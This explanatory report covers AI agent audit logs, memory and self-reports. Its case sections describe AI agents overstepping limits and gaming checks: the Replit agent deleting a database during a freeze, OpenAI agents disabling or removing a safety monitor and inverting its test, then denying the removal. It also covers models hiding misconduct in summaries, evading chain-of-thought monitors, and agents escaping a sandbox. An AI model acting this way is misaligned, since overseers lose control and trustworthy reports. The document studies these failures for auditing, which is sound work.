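# Audit logs and the memory of AI systems: how records go wrong, and how they are checked and corrected

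## What records an AI system leaves and how they can be wrong

An audit log is a record of events kept so that someone other than the actor can later establish what happened. AI agents have made such logs both more necessary and harder to keep. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps to complete a task. Each request to run a command, read a file or query a service is a tool call. Several programs record parts of what an agent does, and the agent records some of it too. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for all of this material: the prompts a model receives, its answers and reasoning, the output of its tools, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. These records have different writers, and different people can change them, which matters to anyone who has to rely on them.

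### One task and its records

The following example is invented, but it is similar to the one in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Dana, an employee of an online shop, tells an agent to inform customer 2041 that a €40 refund is on its way. The agent reads the customer's record at 10:02 and drafts an email at 10:03. It tries to send the email at 10:04, but a filter blocks it because the draft contains the customer's date of birth. At 10:05 the agent writes a new draft without the date of birth. A supervisor approves it at 10:07, and the agent sends it at 10:08.

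The customer database and the mail service each write a **service log**. These logs are valuable evidence because the agent doesn't write them, but they may have large gaps. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, customers cannot turn off entries for administrative changes, but entries for reading data are off by default in every service except BigQuery because they can take up a lot of space. A shop that kept those defaults might have no record of the 10:02 read. Truyo's *Audit Management* reproduces a warning from NIST, the US standards body, that people with privileged access, such as administrators, may inhibit logging or modify the records when they are themselves under audit.

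The **transcript** is the step-by-step record of the run: inputs, tool calls, results and, if the operator keeps it, reasoning. The software that runs the agent writes it, often to a disk that the operator controls. One example is Inspect, a program that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides for testing models. UK AISI's *Log Files* warns, "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it", and the same documentation explains how to load a log, edit it and write it back to the same place. Inspect also does not keep a full copy of the traffic by default. It stores the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error.

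The **chain of thought** is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. Anthropic tells developers that the visible text is a summary, "never the raw chain of thought", and that many of its models return no reasoning text by default. In an older version of the documentation, Anthropic added that one model does the reasoning and another processes the summary. A line such as "the date of birth is not needed here" could therefore be a second model's paraphrase. The reasoning itself reaches users in encrypted blocks, which they send back with each new exchange. For some accounts, Anthropic now rejects a request if someone has modified the messages before such a block, although the user can drop the block and send the request anyway. This check protects what the model receives, but not the copy of the conversation on the operator's disk.

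When the task is over, the agent produces a **self-report**, such as "I have emailed customer 2041 about the refund." The model generates this sentence in the same way as any other text, and nothing ensures that it matches the mail service's log. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) treats agents' claims to have completed steps they never performed as a separate category of error. Anyone who pastes the report into a ticket or an email can also shorten or reword it.

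Finally, the agent may save a note for next time, such as "Customer 2041: refund of €40, prefers email". This is **agent memory**, text or data that an agent stores and retrieves later to guide its actions. The agent writes it, but users and add-on software may also be able to change it. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, they found an add-on that instructed the agent to modify MEMORY.md, a file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. They point out that a compromised add-on could change the agent's behaviour in the same way without anyone noticing.

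### The kinds of error

Each of these records can go wrong in several ways. The examples below all come from the email task.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | An event or a detail is missing | The transcript has no entry for the blocked attempt at 10:04 |
| Fabrication | The record contains an event that never happened | The self-report mentions a phone call to the customer |
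| Distortion | A real event appears with the wrong content | The stored note gives the refund as €400 |
| Staleness | An entry was true once and no longer is | The note still has "prefers email" after the customer has asked for letters |
| Wrong attribution | An entry names the wrong actor or source | The mail log names Dana, because the agent used her account |
| Later alteration | Someone changes an entry after the event | An administrator removes the date of birth from the stored first draft |
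| Misreading by the auditor | The record is right and the reader gets it wrong | An auditor takes the 10:07 approval to cover the first draft |

A record can omit whole events or fields within an event, and Nian and colleagues measure these omissions separately. Completeness is the share of the relevant events that a record contains. The email task had six (the read, the first draft, the blocked attempt, the second draft, the approval and the sending), so a transcript that holds only the read and the sending has a completeness of 2/6, or one third. The second measure is the average share of the necessary fields present in each recorded entry. If an auditor needs four fields per entry (who, when, which customer and what content), and the entry for the read has all four but the entry for the sending has only two, the average is (4/4 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. A log can have perfect completeness but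 score close to zero on fields if every entry shows only that some tool ran.

Because the 10:04 entry is missing, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a second try at getting past a filter. A gap can also mean either that nothing happened or that nothing was recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that software might have to mark the start and end of every phase to settle this, and they count it as an open problem. Software faults can cause such gaps without anyone being dishonest. UK AISI's list of repairs to Inspect includes a fault that let agents' commands bypass the recording of the transcript, and another that dropped events from some tasks while a different task was suppressing its own.

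Memory is especially prone to distortion and staleness. Agents have to condense long histories into short notes, and Lin and colleagues describe how these summaries become too general, lose crucial details or change the meaning. The agent then relies on the note without checking it. Attribution errors are often omissions rather than false names. If one agent hands the email task to another, the log may show the second agent's tool call but not who started the chain. Google Cloud's logs may also redact the caller's email address when a person is denied permission to read data.

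It is hard to prove after the fact that nobody has altered a log. If the shop adds a digital signature to its log on Tuesday, the signature can show that nobody has changed the log since then, but, as Nian and colleagues note, it cannot show whether someone changed it earlier.

Misreading has become a larger problem now that models read many of the logs. Dubois and colleagues say that automated readers sometimes report content that is plainly not in the transcript, and sometimes favour output from models similar to themselves. Simpler tools, such as keyword searches, can miss relevant passages. In a set of cybersecurity tests, the researchers looked for refusals by searching for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but a manual check showed that models also refused in other words. They recommend making an automated reader cite the lines it relies on,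 running several methods side by side, and having a person look at the cases where the methods disagree.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Suppose the customer complains the next day that the email disclosed something it should not have. The shop now has to find out what happened, whether it broke a rule, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues use three terms here. The goal is *accountability*, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system has *auditability* if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

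The terms help to locate a failure. If the shop never recorded approvals, its system lacks auditability for the rule "a supervisor must approve every email that follows a blocked one". Whether the agent broke that rule is then undecidable, and more entries about other matters will not change that. If the approval is in the log but the auditor overlooks it, the system was auditable and the failure was in the auditing.

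Nian and colleagues conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which they break down into five conditions. This conclusion follows almost directly from their definitions. Their evidence is weaker on the harder question of how far real systems meet the conditions. It comes from tools they built themselves, and they acknowledge that they have not carried out a complete audit of any deployed system.

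### Correcting a log and correcting a memory

Suppose the auditor finds that the transcript and the agent's stored note both give the refund as €400, and that the shop paid €400 as a result. The two records contain the same mistake, but they should be corrected in different ways.

People read a log to learn what happened, including what went wrong. If someone replaces €400 with €40 in the transcript, a later reader can no longer explain the payment or tell an honest correction from a cover-up. The correction should therefore be an amendment, a new entry that gives the right figure and leaves the original readable. Inspect has a function of this kind for test scores, which keeps the original score and every later one, with the author of each change and the reason for it. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes a default mode that adds new scores beside the old ones, but also an overwrite mode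 that removes the old ones. The history of changes is also stored in a file that its holder can rewrite, so it is only as reliable as the people who have access to that file.

An agent acts on what it reads in its memory. If the shop adds a correction beneath the faulty note, "€400" stays in memory, and a later search may return it without the correction. Lin and colleagues describe how retrieval can return outdated or only superficially relevant text, and how merging notes can leave contradictions. So the repair has to remove the wrong figure from everything the agent can retrieve, including any summaries built on the note. The shop can move the old note to a log that auditors read and the agent does not, rather than delete it, because the note is the best evidence of why the agent paid ten times too much.

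### Why a cross-check needs independent records

The auditor will usually need a cross-check to discover the wrong figure, which means comparing one record with another that was produced separately. Comparing the self-report with the transcript is a weak check, because the agent writes the self-report from much the same text that the transcript contains. If a tool returned €400 by mistake, both will contain €400, and their agreement proves very little. A match with the payment service's log is stronger evidence, because a different program produces that log.

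Two independent logs also make it possible to estimate how many events both of them missed. A single log cannot provide this, since completeness is a share of a total that nobody knows. The method comes from counts of wild animals, and statisticians used it to estimate the coverage error of the 1950 US census, as *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) recounts. Take some invented figures for a month of email tasks. Log A holds 90 events, log B holds 80, and 72 events are in both. Log A thus caught 72 of the 80 events in log B, or 90%. If the logs are independent, A should have caught about 90% of all the other events too. Its 90 entries are then 90% of the total, and the total is 100:

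estimated total = (events in A × events in B) / events in both = 90 × 80 / 72 = 100

Together, the logs contain 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 different events, so about 2 are missing from both. *A new integrated likelihood for estimating population size in dependent dual-record system* (2019) gives the general formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimator.

*Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (2020) lists several assumptions behind the calculation. Both logs must cover the same set of events. The chance of being recorded must not vary from event to event in a way that the two logs share. Neither log may contain spurious or duplicate entries, and the auditor must match the entries perfectly. Even small violations can change the estimate. For example, if the auditor fails to match 4 of the 72 shared events because the two logs use different names for them, the estimate rises from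 100 to 90 × 80 / 68, or about 106.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail with agents. If both logs send their entries through the same network connection, and 20 more events happen while it is down, the true total is 120 but neither log has any of the 20. The counts are still 90, 80 and 72, so the estimate is still 100, and the auditor believes that 2 events are missing when 22 are. Log A caught 90 of the 120 events (three quarters) and log B caught 80 (two thirds). Independent logs with those rates would share about 120 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 60 events, giving the correct estimate of 90 × 80 / 60 = 120. Because both logs missed the same 20 events, they shared 72 instead, which lowered the estimate to 100.

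*Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) calls this positive dependence, meaning that an event in one source is more likely to be in the other. Negative dependence makes the estimate too high. If the true total is 100 and engineers designed log B to catch the 10 events that log A drops, the overlap falls to 70 and the estimate is about 103, even though the two logs together contain all 100 events.

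Logs kept on separate machines are not necessarily independent. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes dependence that arises from communication between the lists, planned or unplanned, from dependence that arises from the nature of the events and can occur even when the lists operate separately. For instance, a tool call that crashes halfway may be hard for any program to record. The method uses all three counts (events only in A, only in B, and in both) to estimate the total and each log's capture rate, so no data are left to test whether the logs were independent. An auditor has to check this by finding out which software wrote each log, what the two logs have in common, and who could switch them off.

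## Agents' false reports of their own actions: Replit in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026

Most people learn what an agent did from the agent's own report, because reading the transcript takes much longer. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit told a customer that the database it had deleted could not be restored. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent denied that it had removed a safety monitor. Other evidence showed that both statements were false.

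### The deleted database at Replit

On Replit, people can describe an app in ordinary language and have an agent write the code. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app this way and posted about it on X. Most of what follows comes from his posts and a later account by SaaStr. Replit has confirmed only part of it.

Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing things. Hindustan Times' *Scary AI incident* quotes a directive in a project file, "no more changes without explicit permission", and SFist (2025) quotes another, from his screenshots, to show all proposed changes before making them. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. On 17 July, the eighth day, Lemkin was already complaining, in a post that TechTarget quotes, that the agent was covering up bugs with "fake data, fake reports" and lying about a unit test,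 a small program that checks whether a piece of code works.

On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. It could reach the live data because the app used the same database for development and real use, which SaaStr had not realised.

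According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin then asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" In the screenshots, the agent admitted the deletion, wrote that it had "panicked" and called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment". It also told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work for the database. Lemkin added, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database.

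The claim about the rollback was wrong. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had backups and a one-click restore for the whole project. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback that also reverses database changes.

Masad confirmed that the agent deleted data from the production database and that the agent had no access to the right internal documentation. He also acknowledged Lemkin's complaint about the code freeze. He did not mention fake data, fake reports or the unit test. Those accusations, the eleven warnings and the record counts rest on Lemkin's account.

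The agent's confession is much weaker evidence of the deletion than the missing data and Masad's statement, because Lemkin's question already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, and the agent only had to agree. Neither Masad's statement nor the state of the database can confirm the agent's own explanation that it "panicked".

### OpenAI's two cases of October 2026

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in a report on its Alignment Research Blog, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. Both involved a misalignment monitor, a system that checks whether a model is acting against people's intentions.

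Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes the first incident, on 3 October. A researcher asked an agent running on the model GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from employee feedback in Slack, a workplace chat app, and told it not to post anything there. When the monitor for this job stalled, the agent gave the repair to a subagent, a second agent that handles part of a task. Both agents at first concluded that the rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. The first agent then changed its conclusion, and the subagent switched the alerts off. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no one received an alert. The agent truthfully told the researcher that it had sent no messages, but did not mention that the alerts were off.

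In the second incident, on 6 October, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version that had no monitor. Another agent had already told Astra never to disable the monitor, but Astra passed the job to a subagent with a looser instruction, and the subagent removed the monitor from the user's code. The subagent also reversed the automatic test for the monitor so that it passed only if the monitor was absent, and a developer who looked only at the test results would have seen nothing wrong.

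Astra reported that the work was finished and did not mention the monitor. When the user asked about it, Astra answered, "No [] I did not remove an enabled monitor from it", according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. The changed code contradicted this answer, because the link to the monitor was there before the migration but not afterwards. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) adds that Astra had recognised that the new code would leave out the monitoring and had judged the result favourably.

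OpenAI detected both incidents on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News. Neither reached the company's highest severity level, the only one that pages its security team immediately, and no automatic system stopped either run. The agents had weakened monitoring in the software they were working on. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* explains that OpenAI's separate monitoring of its coding agents runs in the service that processes the model's requests, which the agents cannot reach. A record kept there is independent of what the agent writes, but it covers only the agent. OpenAI has seen several other cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off, and the monitor covered the agent but not the deployment.

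OpenAI has since instructed its automatic reviewer of agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to shut down any job that lacks adequate monitoring. The company wrote that it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for why both agents considered keeping the safeguards and then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

### Why asking an agent does not consult a log

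When a user asks an agent what it did, the model generates an answer from its context, the text available to it at that moment, which may include its instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier tool calls. The agent reads a log before answering only if its instructions or its own reasoning lead it to make a tool call to do so. Its answer is more reliable when it does.

The event may no longer be in the model's context. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks the software often replaces earlier parts with a summary. In the email task from the previous section, the summary might read "Emailed customer 2041 about the refund, supervisor approved". This omits the blocked attempt at 10:04 to send the customer's date of birth, so if Dana asks whether the agent ever tried to send it, the model may well answer "No". Delegating work to a subagent can have the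 same effect, because the agent may see only the subagent's closing report and none of the steps.

A summary can also actively mislead. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, from ITPro, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which models had altered the summaries they used to continue their work. One involved an unreleased research model and 27 summaries. *Self-generated prompts & deception*, from Financial Express, reports that in the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 9 July, models in training for the GPT-5.6 series inserted instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misconduct from the user. A model that works from such a summary may keep hiding what happened, even when the events are no longer in its context. False entries in the notes that agents store between tasks can do similar damage over a longer period.

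Questions about motives have the same weakness. If someone asks an agent why it deleted a file, the model writes an explanation only then, which may have little to do with what caused the deletion.

### Error, literal reading or deception

A false report can result from an error, from reading a question or instruction too literally, or from deception, where the model has the right information and gives an answer that hides it. OpenAI and one of its researchers have described the Astra case differently. OpenAI wrote in its report that the agent "falsely claimed" it had not removed the monitor, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). That wording leaves open whether the agent intended to deceive. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that Astra "lied", according to The Vanguard USA, which cites The Verge.

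The Replit agent's claim about the rollback was most likely an error. The agent lacked the documentation, and its claim made the damage look worse than it was, whereas a cover-up would normally play the damage down. Lemkin thought the agent might have made the answer up or might not have known about the recovery options. The fake data he complained of on the eighth day would be closer to deception if it hid bugs, as he describes. Establishing that would require a transcript showing what the agent had in its context when it produced the data.

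Astra's denial is harder to explain as an error, because the agent had earlier recognised that the monitoring would disappear. The denial could still be literally true, depending on the word "enabled". If the code was not yet running, Astra might have removed the link to a monitor without removing a monitor that was switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* reports that the user had asked about "an enabled monitor", in which case the answer simply repeats the user's wording. In Help Net Security's version, the user asked whether Astra had removed the monitor, so the qualification would be Astra's own and would look more like evasion. The answer misled the user in either case, so its being literally true would be a weak excuse.

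The Sol agent first interpreted the rule about messages sensibly and only later adopted the interpretation that silenced the alerts, so its conduct does not fit a simple misunderstanding either.

More evidence could help distinguish between these readings. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools as what investigators need for incidents like these. With the logs, an investigator can first check whether the removal was still in Astra's context when the user asked. If it was not, lost information would be enough to explain the denial. The investigator can then restore the missing information, or reword the question to leave out "enabled", and rerun the agent from that point many times to see how often it gives the same answer. This works only if the saved transcript is accurate, and some transcripts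 contain spoofed tool calls, which are entries that show a different command or result from the real one.

OpenAI plans to rerun its agents from the same point in this way. It will also examine the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it produces text) and build paired evaluations, which change one feature of a task and keep the rest the same. Suppose an agent has to match a reference program that lacks the monitor in one version of the task and a harmless usage counter in the other. If the agent drops the monitor in 30 of 100 runs and the counter in 29, it is copying the reference too faithfully. But if it drops the counter in only 3, something about monitoring makes the difference, which would be good evidence of a tendency to avoid monitoring. It would not show whether a particular denial was meant to deceive.

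### How often agents claim work they did not do

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) says that the most common kind of failure in models already in use includes pretending to have finished a task. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often models took "covert actions", which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The rate was 13% for OpenAI's o3 and 8.7% for its o4-mini. After OpenAI trained versions of both models to read and reason about rules against such conduct, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%. Some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested. Covert actions also include more than false claims about finished work, and both models are now old.

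OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of whether models report their own work truthfully. The first gives a model coding tasks and counts misleading statements in its final message, such as false claims that it completed an action, checked its work or had access to a tool. At the highest reasoning setting, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. The second test gives a model a task that would normally require a web search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the model fails to acknowledge this in its final message. Sol failed the second test ten times as often as Astra. These ratios don't measure how common false reports are in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose coding tasks that were likely to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage it.

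The system card also summarises Apollo's own tests of Astra. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs, Sol's true rate could easily be nine percentage points higher or lower, but the gap between the models is far too large to be chance. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. When it had falsified labels, it sometimes repeated the false claims to a human who asked about them, or withheld a correction. Apollo doesn't regard the low rate as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. At the two highest reasoning settings, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested in 41.1% and 50.6% of samples, and Apollo had only three days for its work.

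The best evidence on ordinary work is OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Researchers kept each task's earlier conversation, had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn with simulated tools, and used a monitor to label misconduct. The monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's turns and 19.46% of Sol's for low-severity misconduct. These flags often concern exaggerated confidence or success but also cover other misconduct, so the share of false completion claims must be lower. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, about one in 1,600 tasks. OpenAI's examples of serious misconduct include disabling monitoring systems. At that rate, a company running 100,000 such tasks a week would see about 63 serious cases, so an incident like the one on 6 October is not surprising even for a model that does well in tests.

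All of these figures come from OpenAI's own publications. Newer models do not always do better. OpenAI cancelled the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done" (The Blaze, *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot*, 2026).

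### What the chain of thought leaves out

An auditor who distrusts an agent's self-report can read its chain of thought. It is hard to observe directly whether this text gives the real causes of an answer, but researchers can introduce a cause themselves and see whether it appears in the text. For the Astra system card, OpenAI used a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In one type of test, researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and check whether it changes the model's answers. A second model, the monitor, then reads the chain of thought and judges whether the addition influenced the answers. In other tests, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took or predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

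The score, called g-mean², combines two rates. One is the share of influenced answers that the monitor detects, and the other is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that detects 80% of the influenced answers and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer detects all the influenced ones but clears none of the others, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

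Astra's chain of thought scored lower than Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed and was sometimes empty. The gap shrank when Astra wrote more, but it did not always disappear. In a set of health questions about a patient's opinion, the researchers' change shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a sensible rationale that looked independent of the change, so a reader would have missed the actual cause. Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so it helps to read the chain of thought and the final answer together.

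On coding tasks that they could not solve honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly called its own a way around the rule. OpenAI says that this is consistent with more motivated reasoning, but does not consider it proof of deliberate concealment. The company now suspects that motivated reasoning may also have played a part in the October incidents.

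Astra can also shape its reasoning on request far better than earlier models. OpenAI gave models problems with an instruction about their reasoning text, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer, so its reasoning text did not show how it got there.

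OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges a decrease in the model's monitorability, or how well monitors can detect its misconduct. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI says that its findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. This is only partly reassuring, because the chain of thought was also less informative in tests where nobody asked Astra to hide anything. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. This suggests that the risk is greatest for misconduct that requires little reasoning, and Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

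The decline also affects the replay of staff tasks, because OpenAI identified misconduct there by judging the chain of thought. A model that writes less about its reasons could receive fewer flags without behaving any better, so Astra's lower count may partly reflect missing evidence. OpenAI has called for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought and is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activations. But Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, said in remarks quoted by Transformer that monitorability "has no good substitute now".

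## Missing log entries: Microsoft 365 Copilot and the 55 websites visited by OpenAI agents

An auditor who trusts neither an agent's self-report nor its chain of thought can turn to service logs, but someone reading a log usually cannot tell when entries are missing. In the summer of 2025, a security researcher found that Microsoft's log did not always show which files Copilot had read. In the autumn of 2026, investigators followed OpenAI's agents through the traces the agents had left on public websites, and found that some had disappeared. Both cases raise the question of when a missing record is evidence that nothing happened.

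### The file names missing from Copilot's log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can answer questions using an organisation's documents. If an employee asks for a summary of a contract, Copilot opens the contract on the employee's behalf. According to Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, the audit log should then show when and how the employee used Copilot, in which Microsoft service, and which stored files Copilot accessed. The log should also include any sensitivity label on a file, such as "confidential". Microsoft also tells customers that if they have auditing turned on, they don't need to take extra steps to log Copilot.

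Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, found a gap in the log on 4 July 2025 while testing a new product feature that relied on it. His account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, describes how Copilot sometimes read a file and returned its contents while the log showed no access. Further tests showed that a user could also cause the gap on purpose, with any file and without technical skill.

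Accounts differ on how much was missing. Korman calls the log "empty", while heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) describes an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says the missing data was in the payload, or details, of entries for files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document store. If the last two accounts are right, the log still contained an entry for the conversation but did not name the file, so an investigator who searched for the employee would learn that a conversation with Copilot had taken place. A search for the contract by name would find nothing under any of the three accounts.

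### What Microsoft told its customers

Korman reported the fault to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July he had noticed a change in Copilot's behaviour, while Microsoft's tracking page still showed the company was trying to reproduce the problem. Microsoft told him on 2 August that it would release the full repair on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. It rated the fault "important", which is below "critical".

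Microsoft did not issue a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability. It said it issues these "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. When Korman objected that Microsoft's published policy did not include this rule, the company pointed to the "important" rating instead. Korman concedes that the policy allows this, though he disagrees with it. On 14 August, Microsoft told him in a call that it had no plans to disclose the fault. All of these replies come from Korman's account. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*, he published the fault himself because Microsoft would not.

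Customers did not have to do anything to get correct entries from 18 August onwards, but their older logs were still unreliable, and they could only allow for that if they knew about it. Microsoft's explanation better suits a fault that does no more harm once it is repaired. Korman mentions companies that use the log to meet the requirements of HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data. Such a company might rely on an incomplete log to assure a regulator that nobody had opened a patient's file through Copilot.

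Korman's evidence is weaker on how many customers had incomplete logs. He wrote in his post for Pistachio that any organisation with Copilot licences probably had a wrong audit log. He had seen the gap arise by chance, but he did not say how often, and he could not provide a screenshot of such a case because Copilot had shortened his chat history. It is also unclear when the problem began. Korman wrote in an update that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed it a year earlier. If so, the affected logs go back to at least the summer of 2024.

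### How much an empty log proves

A missing entry is evidence that nothing happened only to the extent that the log would have recorded the event. Suppose a company is investigating 10,000 Copilot sessions and has reason to believe that in 1 out of 20, the user had Copilot open a file the user should not have read. If the log records 70% of accesses, 350 of these 500 improper sessions leave an entry and 150 do not. The other 9,500 sessions also have no entry for an improper access, because none happened.

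The company therefore has 9,650 sessions without an entry, 150 of which were improper. Finding no entry for a session lowers the probability that it was improper from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 64. If the log captured 99% of accesses, only 5 improper sessions would have no entry, and the probability would be 5 in 9,505, or about 1 in 1,900.

In general, if *p* is the probability of an access before anyone checks the log and *c* is the share of accesses that the log captures, then:

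probability of an access despite no entry = p × (1 − c) / [p × (1 − c) + (1 − p)]

The formula assumes that the log contains no false entries. The result depends heavily on how strong the suspicion was to begin with. Korman gives the example of an employee who collects files before leaving to start a competing company. If other evidence already makes it 50% likely that such an employee used Copilot to read a certain file, an empty log is much less reassuring:

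| Share of accesses the log captures | Probability after an empty log, starting from 5% | Probability after an empty log, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 50% |
| 70% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 1% |

A considerable number of accesses can go unrecorded even when any one session is unlikely to include one. With the 70% log, each session without an entry is probably harmless, but 150 of them are improper. The company could reasonably clear one employee on this evidence, but it could not say that nobody had read the files.

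The calculation also assumes that every access is equally likely to be missing. This assumption fails if users can keep their own accesses out of the log, as they could with Copilot. Suppose the log captures 99% of ordinary accesses, but the users in 100 of the 500 improper sessions know how to keep the file out of it. The log then misses those 100 and 4 of the other 400. The probability of an access despite no entry is 104 in 9,604, or about 1.1%, which is roughly twenty times the probability calculated from the 99% rate alone. An average capture rate can therefore be badly misleading in an investigation of deliberate misconduct, because the log is least informative about the people who most want to avoid it.

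Nobody has published what share of Copilot events the audit log captured before the repair. An organisation can estimate such a share by checking a sample of events against another record, if one exists.

### Why the repair did not restore old entries

Software writes a log entry at the time of the event, using the information it has then. When Copilot read the contract in June, it had the file's name. If it did not pass the name to the log, a repair in August could not recover it, because the repair only changed how Copilot handled later requests. Asking Copilot the same question again would not help much either, since it would show which files Copilot opens now, after people may have edited, moved or deleted some of them.

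Repairing a log can also make it misleading. If employees have Copilot read 1,000 files every month, and the log captures 70% of them before the repair and all of them afterwards, the monthly count rises from 700 to 1,000. Someone who doesn't know about the repair would conclude that the use of Copilot had grown by more than 40%. A dated amendment stating that entries from before 18 August 2025 may lack file names would prevent this without changing the entries. Customers could not add such a note if they didn't know about the fault.

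SharePoint's ordinary record of who opened which file could not fill the gap because, according to Pistachio, it does not show a file that Copilot reads as a normal access by the user. The file appears only as an interaction with Copilot, which is the record that had the gap. Korman considers this design correct, since the user did not open the file directly.

Other records might help narrow down which files Copilot read. If the organisation kept Copilot's answers, a summary may reveal which document it came from. The permissions in force at the time show which files the employee could have accessed. If the log does contain entries without file names, an investigator can list them and ask the employees about them, although many will come from questions that involved no file. Emails and downloads from the minutes after a conversation can show what someone did with the information. None of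 these records proves that Copilot read a particular file, but together they may make it much more or less likely that it did.

### Tracing OpenAI's agents from outside

In the second case, investigators at Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, had no access to the main log. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes how they spent 48 hours using only public data to follow up reports that OpenAI's agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations. The agents had apparently received ordinary research tasks, such as finding health statistics, possibly as part of a test. They ran in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, and got around its limits by having public web services open pages for them.

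In *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, Smalley (2026) reports that the agents targeted 55 websites from March to 20 September. These included the sites of the Mayo Clinic (a US hospital group), the International Energy Agency, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Most of the data the agents collected was public.

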